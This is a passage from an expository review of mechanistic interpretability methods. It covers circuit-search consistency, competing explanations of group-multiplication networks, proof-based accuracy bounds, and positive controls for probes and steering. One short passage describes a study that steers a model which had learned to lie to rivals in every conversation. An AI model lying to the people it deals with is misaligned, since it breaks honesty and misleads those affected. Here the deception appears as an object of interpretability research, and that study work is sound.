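Over all pairs of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the circuits found and 42.3% for random sets, so the searches were more consistent than chance overall. But more than a third of these pairs consist of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. Without the two largest sizes, the flip rate for the circuits found is about 45%. The searches were more consistent than chance only up to 200 edges, because larger random sets involve nearly every head and MLP block and so almost always lead to the same statement.

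The share of specifications that produced no circuit varied by metric. It was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, and 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the intended quarter. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

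### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, held the settings fixed and varied the tokens in the prompts. In their copying task, the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again. They drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate samples per condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

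Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by 39% to 80%, a small but statistically reliable difference. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared edges and the complete circuit. The team calls such misleading differences phantom specialisation.

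A likely cause is redundancy. When two routes can perform the same function, ACDC may keep only one, as with the OR gates in planted circuits. A small difference between prompts can determine which one it keeps.

To check that the transfer test does not always find a shared mechanism, the team also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations in six models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

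### Two tests of sameness

Mahale saw that phantom specialisation could undermine the multiverse result. If searches merely pick different members of a set of equivalent circuits, disagreement about edges says little about the mechanism. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015:

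$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right on 80% of prompts would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ by chance, for a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.5. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. This is raw agreement, and the circuits were right on 88% to 96% of examples on average. At those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 93% of examples. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples, and only weak evidence against Mahale's result.

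They also replaced the model's residual stream at the last token with its value on a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. An activation that late may already contain the answer, whatever mechanism produced it. The transfer test is still the best evidence for a single mechanism.

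A kappa near zero doesn't show that two circuits implement different mechanisms either. The full GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one in this task, so nearly all of a circuit's errors come from the parts it leaves out or the activations that replace them. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism could therefore fail on different prompts. Some of Mahale's circuits hardly performed the task, with average accuracy ranging from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes. His grid also used gradient-based edge scoring. In the larger Pythia models, circuits from one such method, EAP-IG, recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy when they were the same size as ACDC's circuits.

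The two studies therefore measure different things, on different models and tasks. Mahale tested whether circuits from different settings make the same errors, while Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found on one kind of input help on another. Running the transfer test on the Mahale circuits that perform the task well would show whether the two conclusions conflict.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

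A circuit that gives every answer correctly can still support different explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave every answer correctly. On average, each of these had 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. An interpretation was valid only if the values assigned to a neuron's inputs always determined the value assigned to the neuron.

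A smaller network shows how one circuit can have two valid readings. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and computes

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2(a+b)), \qquad y = 6 - 3h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To read each neuron as a gate, a researcher has to divide its three values into "off" and "on". If 1 counts as "on" for both neurons, $h_1$ means "at least one" and $h_2$ means "not both", and the output is 1 when both are on. If 1 counts as "off", $h_1$ means "both" and $h_2$ means "neither", and the output is 1 when both are off. Both readings describe correct algorithms for XOR, so the network's behaviour can't be used to choose between them. A more detailed description removes the conflict, since $h_1$ counts the ones in the input.

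Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When they repeated the circuit search on networks with 2 to 5 neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

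These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement that matters to researchers, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one redundant edge. The networks were also tiny, and training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem for researchers who do need one, because selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in the group's experiments.

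### Noise, settings or several true descriptions

Searches on different samples of prompts can find different circuits even when only one circuit is correct. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average over prompts that a search estimates from a sample. When they computed exactly the effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

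The uncertainty of an average over $n$ prompts is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With 100 prompts, the uncertainty is 5% of the mean for an exact score whose standard deviation is half its mean, and over 10% for an estimate whose standard deviation exceeds its mean. An edge whose score is within that margin of the cutoff may enter the circuit for one sample of prompts and not for another. In one study, resampling the prompts 100 times and repeating the search gave an average overlap of 56% across three models and three tasks. The study's tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable is 80%.

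They also varied the settings. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's circuit overlapped with the median circuit by only 7%. All seven variants returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The low overlap shows that the settings matter, but none of these circuits reproduces the model's behaviour well enough to be a rival explanation.

A researcher can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Disagreement from noise appears when the researcher keeps the settings fixed and draws a new sample of prompts, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Disagreement from settings remains however many prompts there are. It disappears if the analysts agree on a setting, though that setting is not necessarily correct. Sometimes both settings are legitimate because they measure different things, as with zero and resample ablation in the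 planted circuits. If there are several true descriptions, more than one circuit or reading will pass every test, even with unlimited data and identical settings.

In Mahale's grid, prompt sampling had little effect compared with the settings. Fixing the random seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

The causes can also combine. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own. The sample apparently determined which of several adequate circuits ACDC returned. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not tell whether the model has several independent routes to the answer or different small parts of one mechanism are enough to pass the test. They suggest ablating several circuits to find out.

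## Three accounts of a small network that multiplies group elements

Two teams trained the same kind of small network to multiply group elements and published incompatible accounts of how it works. Two analysts may find different IOI circuits because they chose different settings, but that doesn't explain this disagreement. A third team later found a structure in the weights that the first two teams had missed.

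### The task

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. The 120 permutations of the numbers 1 to 5 form a group called $S_5$, in which the product $xy$ means applying $y$ and then $x$.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1.

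A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For example, each permutation of five items has a $5 \times 5$ matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers. These matrices never change a list of five equal numbers, and removing that direction leaves the $4 \times 4$ matrices of the standard representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. The sign representation assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ to one made of an odd number.

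The network receives $x$ and $y$ and gives each possible answer $z$ a score:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big).$$

Neuron $i$ has one number for each left input, one for each right input and one for each answer, and $c(z)$ is a constant. The $S_5$ networks had 128 neurons and learned to answer almost all of the 14,400 input pairs correctly after training on only part of them.

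### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network looks up the representation matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer to get $\rho(xy)$, and scores each answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$. The correct answer scores highest because it makes this product the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of the five objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1, so the correct answer scores 4 and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

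Chughtai and colleagues drew evidence from one $S_5$ network, whose scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation, 0.509 with those of the sign representation and zero with the others. Together, the two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the matrices of these two representations. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that matched $\rho(xy)$ in the standard representation, the loss rose from $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ had no effect.

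Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the activations with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure first keeps only the part of the activations that is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(xy)$. If that part is varied enough, a change of basis will always turn it into $\rho(xy)$. In the neurons that used the standard representation, that part made up only 11.3% of the variance. They also showed how ReLUs do the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations.

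They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups, but could not explain why $S_5$ networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size.

### Comparing cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks of the same design on $S_5$ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. They noticed that a neuron's left and right weights took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole coset. In one example, the left weight depends on which number $x$ sends to 1, and the right weight depends on where $y$ sends 5.

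| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight if $x$ sends $k$ to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | $-2$ | $-4$ |
| Right weight if $y$ sends 5 to $k$ | $-4$ | $-2$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two weights cancel only when $y$ sends 5 to some $k$ and $x$ sends the same $k$ to 1, so that $xy$ sends 5 to 1. For example, they cancel if $y$ sends 5 to 3 and $x$ sends 3 to 1. If the sum is positive, then, the product does not send 5 to 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a second neuron with all signs reversed can detect them. Each such pair of neurons helps rule out one coset, and 25 cosets of this kind are enough to identify any permutation.

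Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this mechanism just as well. If the network counts how many numbers $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place, that count always equals the trace in the standard representation plus 1, so a high correlation with the trace is consistent with both accounts. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the weights stored matrices or that the hidden layer multiplied them. The two accounts can't be equivalent, since $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only 7 irreducible representations. But Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron's weights used just one representation.

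### Interventions that also fit another mechanism

To test the coset account, Stander and colleagues altered the trained networks. If the account is right, reversing the sign of only the left weights should prevent the cancellation, while reversing both sides should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron would then detect both positive and negative sums. All three predictions held. Stander and colleagues considered the last result especially informative, because the matrix account did not predict it.

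In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so a network can't solve the task by comparing cosets. The table shows averages over 128 networks of each kind.

| Change | $S_5$: accuracy | $S_5$: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
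|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap left and right weights | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse sign on both sides | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse sign on the left only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean $+1$ | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
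| Add noise with mean $-1$ | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The interventions had essentially the same effects on networks that can't be using cosets. Their results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it. The improvement from replacing ReLU with the absolute value has a simpler explanation. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$ and the contributions of the $t/2$ terms cancel across neurons, only $|t|/2$ affects the scores. Using $|t|$ instead roughly doubles every score, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

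### Five vectors that the permutations rearrange

Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern in the weights. In the standard representation, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors $b_1, \dots, b_5$ in four dimensions, so that $\rho(x)$ moves $b_k$ to $b_{x(k)}$. In the simplest case, the network has a neuron for every pair $(i, j)$ of these vectors, with weights proportional to

$$l(x) = b_i \cdot \rho(x)a, \qquad r(y) = -a \cdot \rho(y)b_j, \qquad u(z) = -\,b_i \cdot \rho(z)b_j .$$

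The vector $a$ is the same for all these neurons, and $v_k = a \cdot b_k$ is the position of $b_k$ along $a$. If $x$ sends $k$ to $i$, the left weight is $v_k$, and if $y$ sends $j$ to $m$, the right weight is $-v_m$. The neuron in the coset example has $i = 1$, $j = 5$ and the values 4, 2, 0, $-2$ and $-4$ for $v_1$ to $v_5$. Its weights are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, and come from the matrices of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that any weights with both properties have this form.

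The formulas also show how the neurons work together. Adding up all 25 neurons gives each answer a fixed score minus a multiple of the penalty

$$P(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{w(k)} - v_k\big), \qquad w = x^{-1} z\, y^{-1} .$$

If $z = xy$, then $w$ leaves every number in place and the penalty is 0. For any other answer, the five differences still add up to zero. If the values $v_k$ are all different, at least one difference is positive, so the answer is penalized. With the values in the example, the penalty is 2 if $w$ swaps 1 and 2, and 8 if it swaps 1 and 5.

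In this account the network never multiplies two matrices, yet its scores resemble the traces. With the example values, the scores and traces have a correlation of 0.73 over all 120 possible answers. The correlation isn't perfect because the trace is the same for every single-swap error, while the penalty depends on which numbers $w$ swaps. The resemblance explains how the matrix account could fit so much of the data. Ablating $\rho(xy)$ could not distinguish the two accounts because the scores depend on the product in both.

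The coset account was closer to the actual computation but incomplete. Many sets of weights cancel at the right places, and some would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Stander and colleagues did not say how the network arrives at one of these sets or how strongly each neuron should lower an answer's score, and they left out the constant $c(z)$. So the conflict was not a case of non-identifiability, in which several complete explanations fit equally well.

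The new account also solved the puzzle of the two representations whose matrices are the same size. The standard representation needs a set of 5 vectors, and therefore at least 25 neurons. The other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons, most of the 128 available.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a description of its mechanism, and return a share of inputs that the network is guaranteed to get right. The bound must hold even if the description is wrong.

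The program first builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly and calculates how far the correct answer leads every wrong one. It then calculates the most the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the real network raises no wrong answer by more than 4 and lowers the correct one by at most 3, the real network must still choose the correct answer. The program counts the inputs for which the lead is large enough to guarantee this.

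Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A useful explanation should reduce the computation needed. For a group with $|G|$ elements and a network with $m$ neurons, testing every input takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$, while the programs based on explanations take time proportional to $m|G|^2$. The five-vector account saves time because the penalty depends only on $w$. The correct answer has the same lead for every input pair, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once.

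For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, testing every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The five-vector program took 0.75 seconds and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but it proved nothing for about half. The coset program proved nothing for any network, even when Wu and colleagues trained networks without the constant that the coset account ignores. The matrix account doesn't describe a complete idealised network because it doesn't specify what the ReLUs do.

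Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from the five-vector account. In some, the vector $a$ varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, neurons for some pairs were missing. The average bound was 91.7% for the networks that fitted the account and 50.4% for all 100, so those that did not fit contributed almost nothing to the overall average. Yet all 100 had the patterns in their weights that the two earlier teams had described, so another check for those patterns would have passed every network.

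The proof is more demanding because it has to account for what the explanation leaves out. Chughtai and colleagues could treat unexplained variance in the neurons as noise if removing it did no damage. In a proof, any difference between the real and idealised networks increases the possible error and can reduce the bound to zero. The running time also counts against an explanation that merely lists what the network does on each input.

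A bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation, though. To turn the informal coset account into a program, Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions, some of which they acknowledge may have been too strict. A high bound doesn't show that the explanation is the only possible one. The savings were also modest, about a factor of three on a network small enough to test completely, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether useful bounds are possible for language models.

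### What an audit would have needed

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for auditing standards. They name the studies by Chughtai and Stander as the conflicting pair and credit a 2025 paper by Wu, evidently the published version of the five-vector study, with reconciling them. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and turn what they learn into guidelines. Mahale presents the measurements of the IOI circuits as a response to this call.

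Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier experimental setup, and the two accounts could be compared closely enough for Wu and colleagues to show what each had missed. Lan and colleagues describe both accounts as partly correct, but they are not quite right that inconsistent methods made the two incomparable.

Under one proposed guideline, auditors would check that researchers had tested their claims with interventions. Both early studies would have passed, since one used ablations and the other used ablations and altered networks. Another guideline, that researchers run their method on a case where it should fail, would have been more useful. Repeating the interventions on addition modulo 53 was such a test, and Stander and colleagues could have run it before publishing.

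## Tracing a conflict to the assumption that failed

In most of the earlier cases, two results conflicted because one method relied on an assumption that did not hold for the model under study. A researcher who meets a similar conflict can check the same assumption first. The table lists these patterns of conflict and a test for each assumption.

| Pattern | Assumption most often at fault | Follow-up test | Case |
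|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds | The labels match the variable that the model stores | Change the labels, or split the data by a second variable, and retrain the linear probe | Black and white against "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT |
| A probe succeeds and an intervention has no effect | The model uses the information, at that layer and along that direction | Edit other layers and several layers at once, use the difference between class averages, and try removing the information | Truthfulness probes; the last two layers of the Othello models |
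| Patching one direction changes the output and patching the whole component does not | The patch creates no pathway that is dormant in normal operation | Patch only the part of the direction that can affect the component's output, and find out what writes to it and reads from it | Name order in an MLP block of GPT-2 small |
| A component's direct effect is large and ablating it does little | Later components do not compensate | Hold later components and the normalisation factor at their normal values, or ablate groups | Name mover heads |
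| A dictionary misses what a probe finds | Sparse features match the concept and cover it | Combine several features, and train a probe on the reconstructed activations | Othello squares; harmful requests |
| A path in an attribution graph fails in the model | The transcoder takes the same steps as the model | Cut the connection between the two layers in the original model | The XOR network and its cross-layer transcoder |
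| A search misses part of a known circuit | The search and the reference circuit use the same definition of ablation | Redefine the reference circuit for the ablation that the search uses | Compiled Tracr models |
| Two searches find different circuits for one task | The task has only one valid circuit | Test whether edges found by one search help on the other's inputs | Copying in Pythia; indirect object identification |
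| Two accounts pass the same interventions | A false account would fail them | Repeat the interventions on a network for which the account cannot be true | Group multiplication |

Each row draws on only one or two cases, so the table shows where to look first and can't settle what went wrong.

Researchers seldom write such assumptions down. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists them by method. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and claims about SAE features assume that the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than another basis. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 more papers, but the two coders for those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could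 not have included such a section.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The method may measure something other than what the claim is about, the estimate may be noisy, the best explanation of the chosen kind may still fit badly, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Only the last two reveal much about the model, so a researcher should rule out the first two before changing their view of how the model works.

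### Do both methods address the same variable, layer and inputs?

Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe and an ablation estimate different quantities, so it helps to write down what each experiment measures, at which layer and token, and on which inputs. Two experiments with the same label can differ in all of these respects.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) gives an example in which one label covers two variables. Researchers have trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still writing out its reasoning, and have taken a good score as a sign that the model has already decided. But just before the model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. Han and colleagues therefore trained two probes on the same activations, one for the candidate the model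 was about to mention and one for its final answer. They looked at the token before the first mention of a wrong candidate, in puzzles where the model had not yet named the right one.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance). Testing an answer probe only one token before the model wrote its answer would have given 85.7% accuracy, compared with 18.2% sixteen tokens earlier. The pattern did not hold for a different kind of probe on multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-8B, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention, even before the model had referred to any option.

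The layer where a probe is most accurate may be a poor place to change the property it detects. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that probes for a speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, a speech recognition model, were most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. Across layers, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. In HuBERT, another speech model, probes for a speaker's age were most accurate at layer 13, steering helped most at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64. Probing can therefore help find the layer to edit in one model but not in another.

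Two researchers can use the same name for a task but test different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing search methods to datasets that mixed two tasks, and the methods returned a single circuit even though the model handled the tasks through distinct mechanisms. Circuits found on variants of one task shared few edges, and some reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on the other variants. The poor transfer is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the low overlap, as the copying circuits in Pythia showed.

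### Do the instruments pass a positive control?

A positive control applies a method to a case where the researcher has good reason to expect an effect. If the method finds nothing there, a null result elsewhere is uninformative.

Han and colleagues tested whether the information their probes read affected what the model wrote. They steered the activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a chosen candidate, with a push 0.4 times as long as the activation. As a control, they applied the push where the model gives its final answer, to make it choose another candidate. The push changed none of 400 answers. Steering before the mention of a wrong candidate changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was running. They had decided in advance that a failed control would make the experiment uninterpretable, and they reported it that way. Without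 the control, they could easily have concluded that the model does not use the information.

Han and colleagues then tried a different edit at layer 20, replacing the whole activation just before the model mentioned one candidate with one from just before a mention of another. The model wrote the other candidate's name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Edits at this layer can therefore change what the model writes next. This doesn't validate the steering experiment, which used a different edit, and they note that success was close to guaranteed because the replacement activation had to contain the next word. The swaps hardly changed the final answer (0.5% of cases, against 0.3% without a swap). Because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, they did not conclude that the answer is insensitive to the swap.

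Some studies have no positive control to run. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering along a direction associated with an action produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same length. The paper reports that no direction is known to steer this model. An explicit instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning produced the intended action in only 1.0% of cases, so the action may be hard to change by any means.

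A control can also work in one layer and fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing an SAE feature harms the model's prediction of the concept that the feature seems to represent. As a positive control, it removed the gradient of the model's score for the concept's word, a direction that should matter. It then counted how often the test detected the damage and how often the removal hurt predictions of the concept less than other predictions.

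| Model and layer | Damage detected | Concept hurt less than other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

In layer 8 of the larger model, the control failed, so a feature that fails the test there may still matter. The study uses the control only for the smaller model. It also warns that it used the same score to judge where the control was valid and to measure how often the control detected damage, so the high detection rates depend partly on that choice.

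An intervention can work without changing the measured outcome if that outcome is already at its limit. Jayabahu steered a model that had learned to lie to rivals every time. At each small steering strength, it still lied in all 1,000 conversations, so any increase in honesty was at most about 0.3 percentage points. The test couldn't have detected a decrease, because the share of truthful answers was already zero.

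Probes need positive controls too. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations and retrained their answer probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% on the unaltered activations. The probe could detect a weak signal of this form, although the model might represent the answer along another direction. On a set of logic puzzles, the probe missed the signal at a tenth of full strength, so a low score there is weaker evidence that the answer is absent. In a later experiment, training reduced the loss of only 2 of 12 probes for the next mention, and they discarded that part of the study instead of reporting that the information was absent.

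A successful intervention along one direction is usually compared with the same intervention along a random direction, but the random one may make a smaller edit even if both vectors have length 1. If two activations differ by 6 along the tested direction and by 1 along the random one, swapping their projections along the tested direction moves each activation six times as far as swapping them along the random one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore measures the size of the edits and adds a comparison direction that comes from the same fitting procedure with the variable's identity scrambled.

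### Does the result survive small changes?

Positive controls should come before robustness tests because a broken instrument can give very stable results. Steering code that does nothing will show no effect at any layer, strength or random seed, and that consistency would look like strong evidence that steering has no effect.

Once the instruments work, the researcher can vary choices that should not matter, such as the sample of prompts, the random seed and the prompt's format. Han and colleagues trained each probe three times. In Qwen3.5-4B at layer 27, the final answer led the next mention by 31.8 and 35.2 percentage points in two runs but trailed it by 34.5 points in the third. The final answer's average lead of 10.8 points is not close to the result of any run. In the third run, the final-answer probe had not improved on held-out data during training.

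Other choices do matter, and varying them shows how far a result extends. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that steering did not reliably change risk-taking in Gemma 3 4B. The experiment used one direction at layer 18 and edited only the final token, and the paper limits its conclusion to that setup. The kind of edit also matters. In the Pythia study, removing some SAE features had no detectable effect, but adding them to text where they were inactive did. Overall, 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests.

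If a conflict disappears when the researcher changes the layer or the kind of edit, the original claim was too broad and should be stated more narrowly.

If the conflict persists through all these checks, the account of the model needs revising. The revision may replace the variable, as in Othello, or add a mechanism, as with the backup heads. Several explanations may also fit equally well, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on the cause. If many probes or dictionaries fit the same activations, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they accept, for instance by limiting the probe's capacity. If the model itself contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone, such restrictions don't help, and researchers need more targeted interventions.

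### One conflict from start to finish

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes its impression of a story as it reads. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger and other emotions, each from 0 to 10. They also trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations at the last token of the story so far, with no rating question in the prompt. At layer 9, the probes' typical error on emotions was about 0.9 points. But steering along a probe's direction at a single layer did not change the ratings as intended.

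Both experiments use the same model and the same kind of story, and the probe predicts the same rating that steering is meant to change. The results therefore really conflict, at least in the sense that success at reading the rating did not carry over to steering it.

The steering method passes a positive control, although Bigelow and colleagues did not present it as one. Steering at a single layer, along the difference between average activations on contrasting examples, changed the ratings, so this kind of edit can move them.

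Although the earlier steering attempt failed, steering along the probe's direction at seven layers together changed the ratings. This rules out the simplest revision of the account, that the model represents a story's mood but ignores it when rating the story. It also fits the point in *Lagged Coupling* (2026) that a failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction tests only whether a direction that works for reading a property also works for changing it.

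Two explanations remain. Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers corrected the single edit, much as later layers restored a flipped disc in Othello-GPT. Alternatively, pushing along the probe's direction may have had only a weak effect, as it did for truthfulness. Suppose that only the part of a push along the mean difference has any effect, that the cosine between the probe's direction and the mean difference is 0.3, and that pushes at different layers add up. One push along the probe's direction then has an effect of 0.3, seven have an effect of 2.1, and one push along the mean difference has an effect of 1. This matches the results without any correction by later layers. It also fits the finding that steering with probes had a larger maximum effect than steering with mean differences. If later layers did correct the edit, we would still need to explain why they would cancel one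 kind of push but not the other.

The cosine of 0.3 is an assumption, though, taken from the range that Sadeghi and Becker measured for other concepts. Seeing the edit fade in later layers would not show that those layers cancelled it, because an edit along a poor direction may also fade. A better test, borrowed from the study of self-repair, would steer one layer along the probe's direction while holding the outputs of later layers on the story's tokens at their normal values and letting the question's tokens respond freely. If the ratings now changed, later layers had been cancelling the edit. If they did not, the direction would more likely be the problem, but holding those outputs fixed could also block steps that the model needs to turn its impression into a rating.

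The procedure therefore shows only that the model's ratings depend on something closely related to what the probes read, and that the single-layer failure came from the direction, later correction, or both.

### Several failures at once

That conflict was fairly easy to trace because the researchers had already found an edit that worked. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a conflict in which several assumptions fail together. They asked models who is to leave in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where the answer is Mary, and "John promised Mary to leave", where it is John. They used 48 test sentences in English, Chinese and German. On the "promised" type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25.0% of questions correctly, while a linear probe reached 90.3%. Steering along the probe's direction or a mean difference corrected no wrong answers at any strength.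 Patching activations from other sentences helped most about ten layers after the probe's best layer. Lu and colleagues infer that the model encodes the answer but that instruction tuning moves the form it can use to later layers.

Their own checks suggest other causes. When they tested the probe on verbs that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points in every model but the largest, so in the smaller models it relied partly on memorized verbs. The behavioural score also depends on how it is measured. With a different answer format, averaged over both orders of the options, the same small model got 64.6% of the "promised" sentences right. The conflict could come from the wrong variable, measure of behaviour, direction or layer, and correcting one would not rule out the others.

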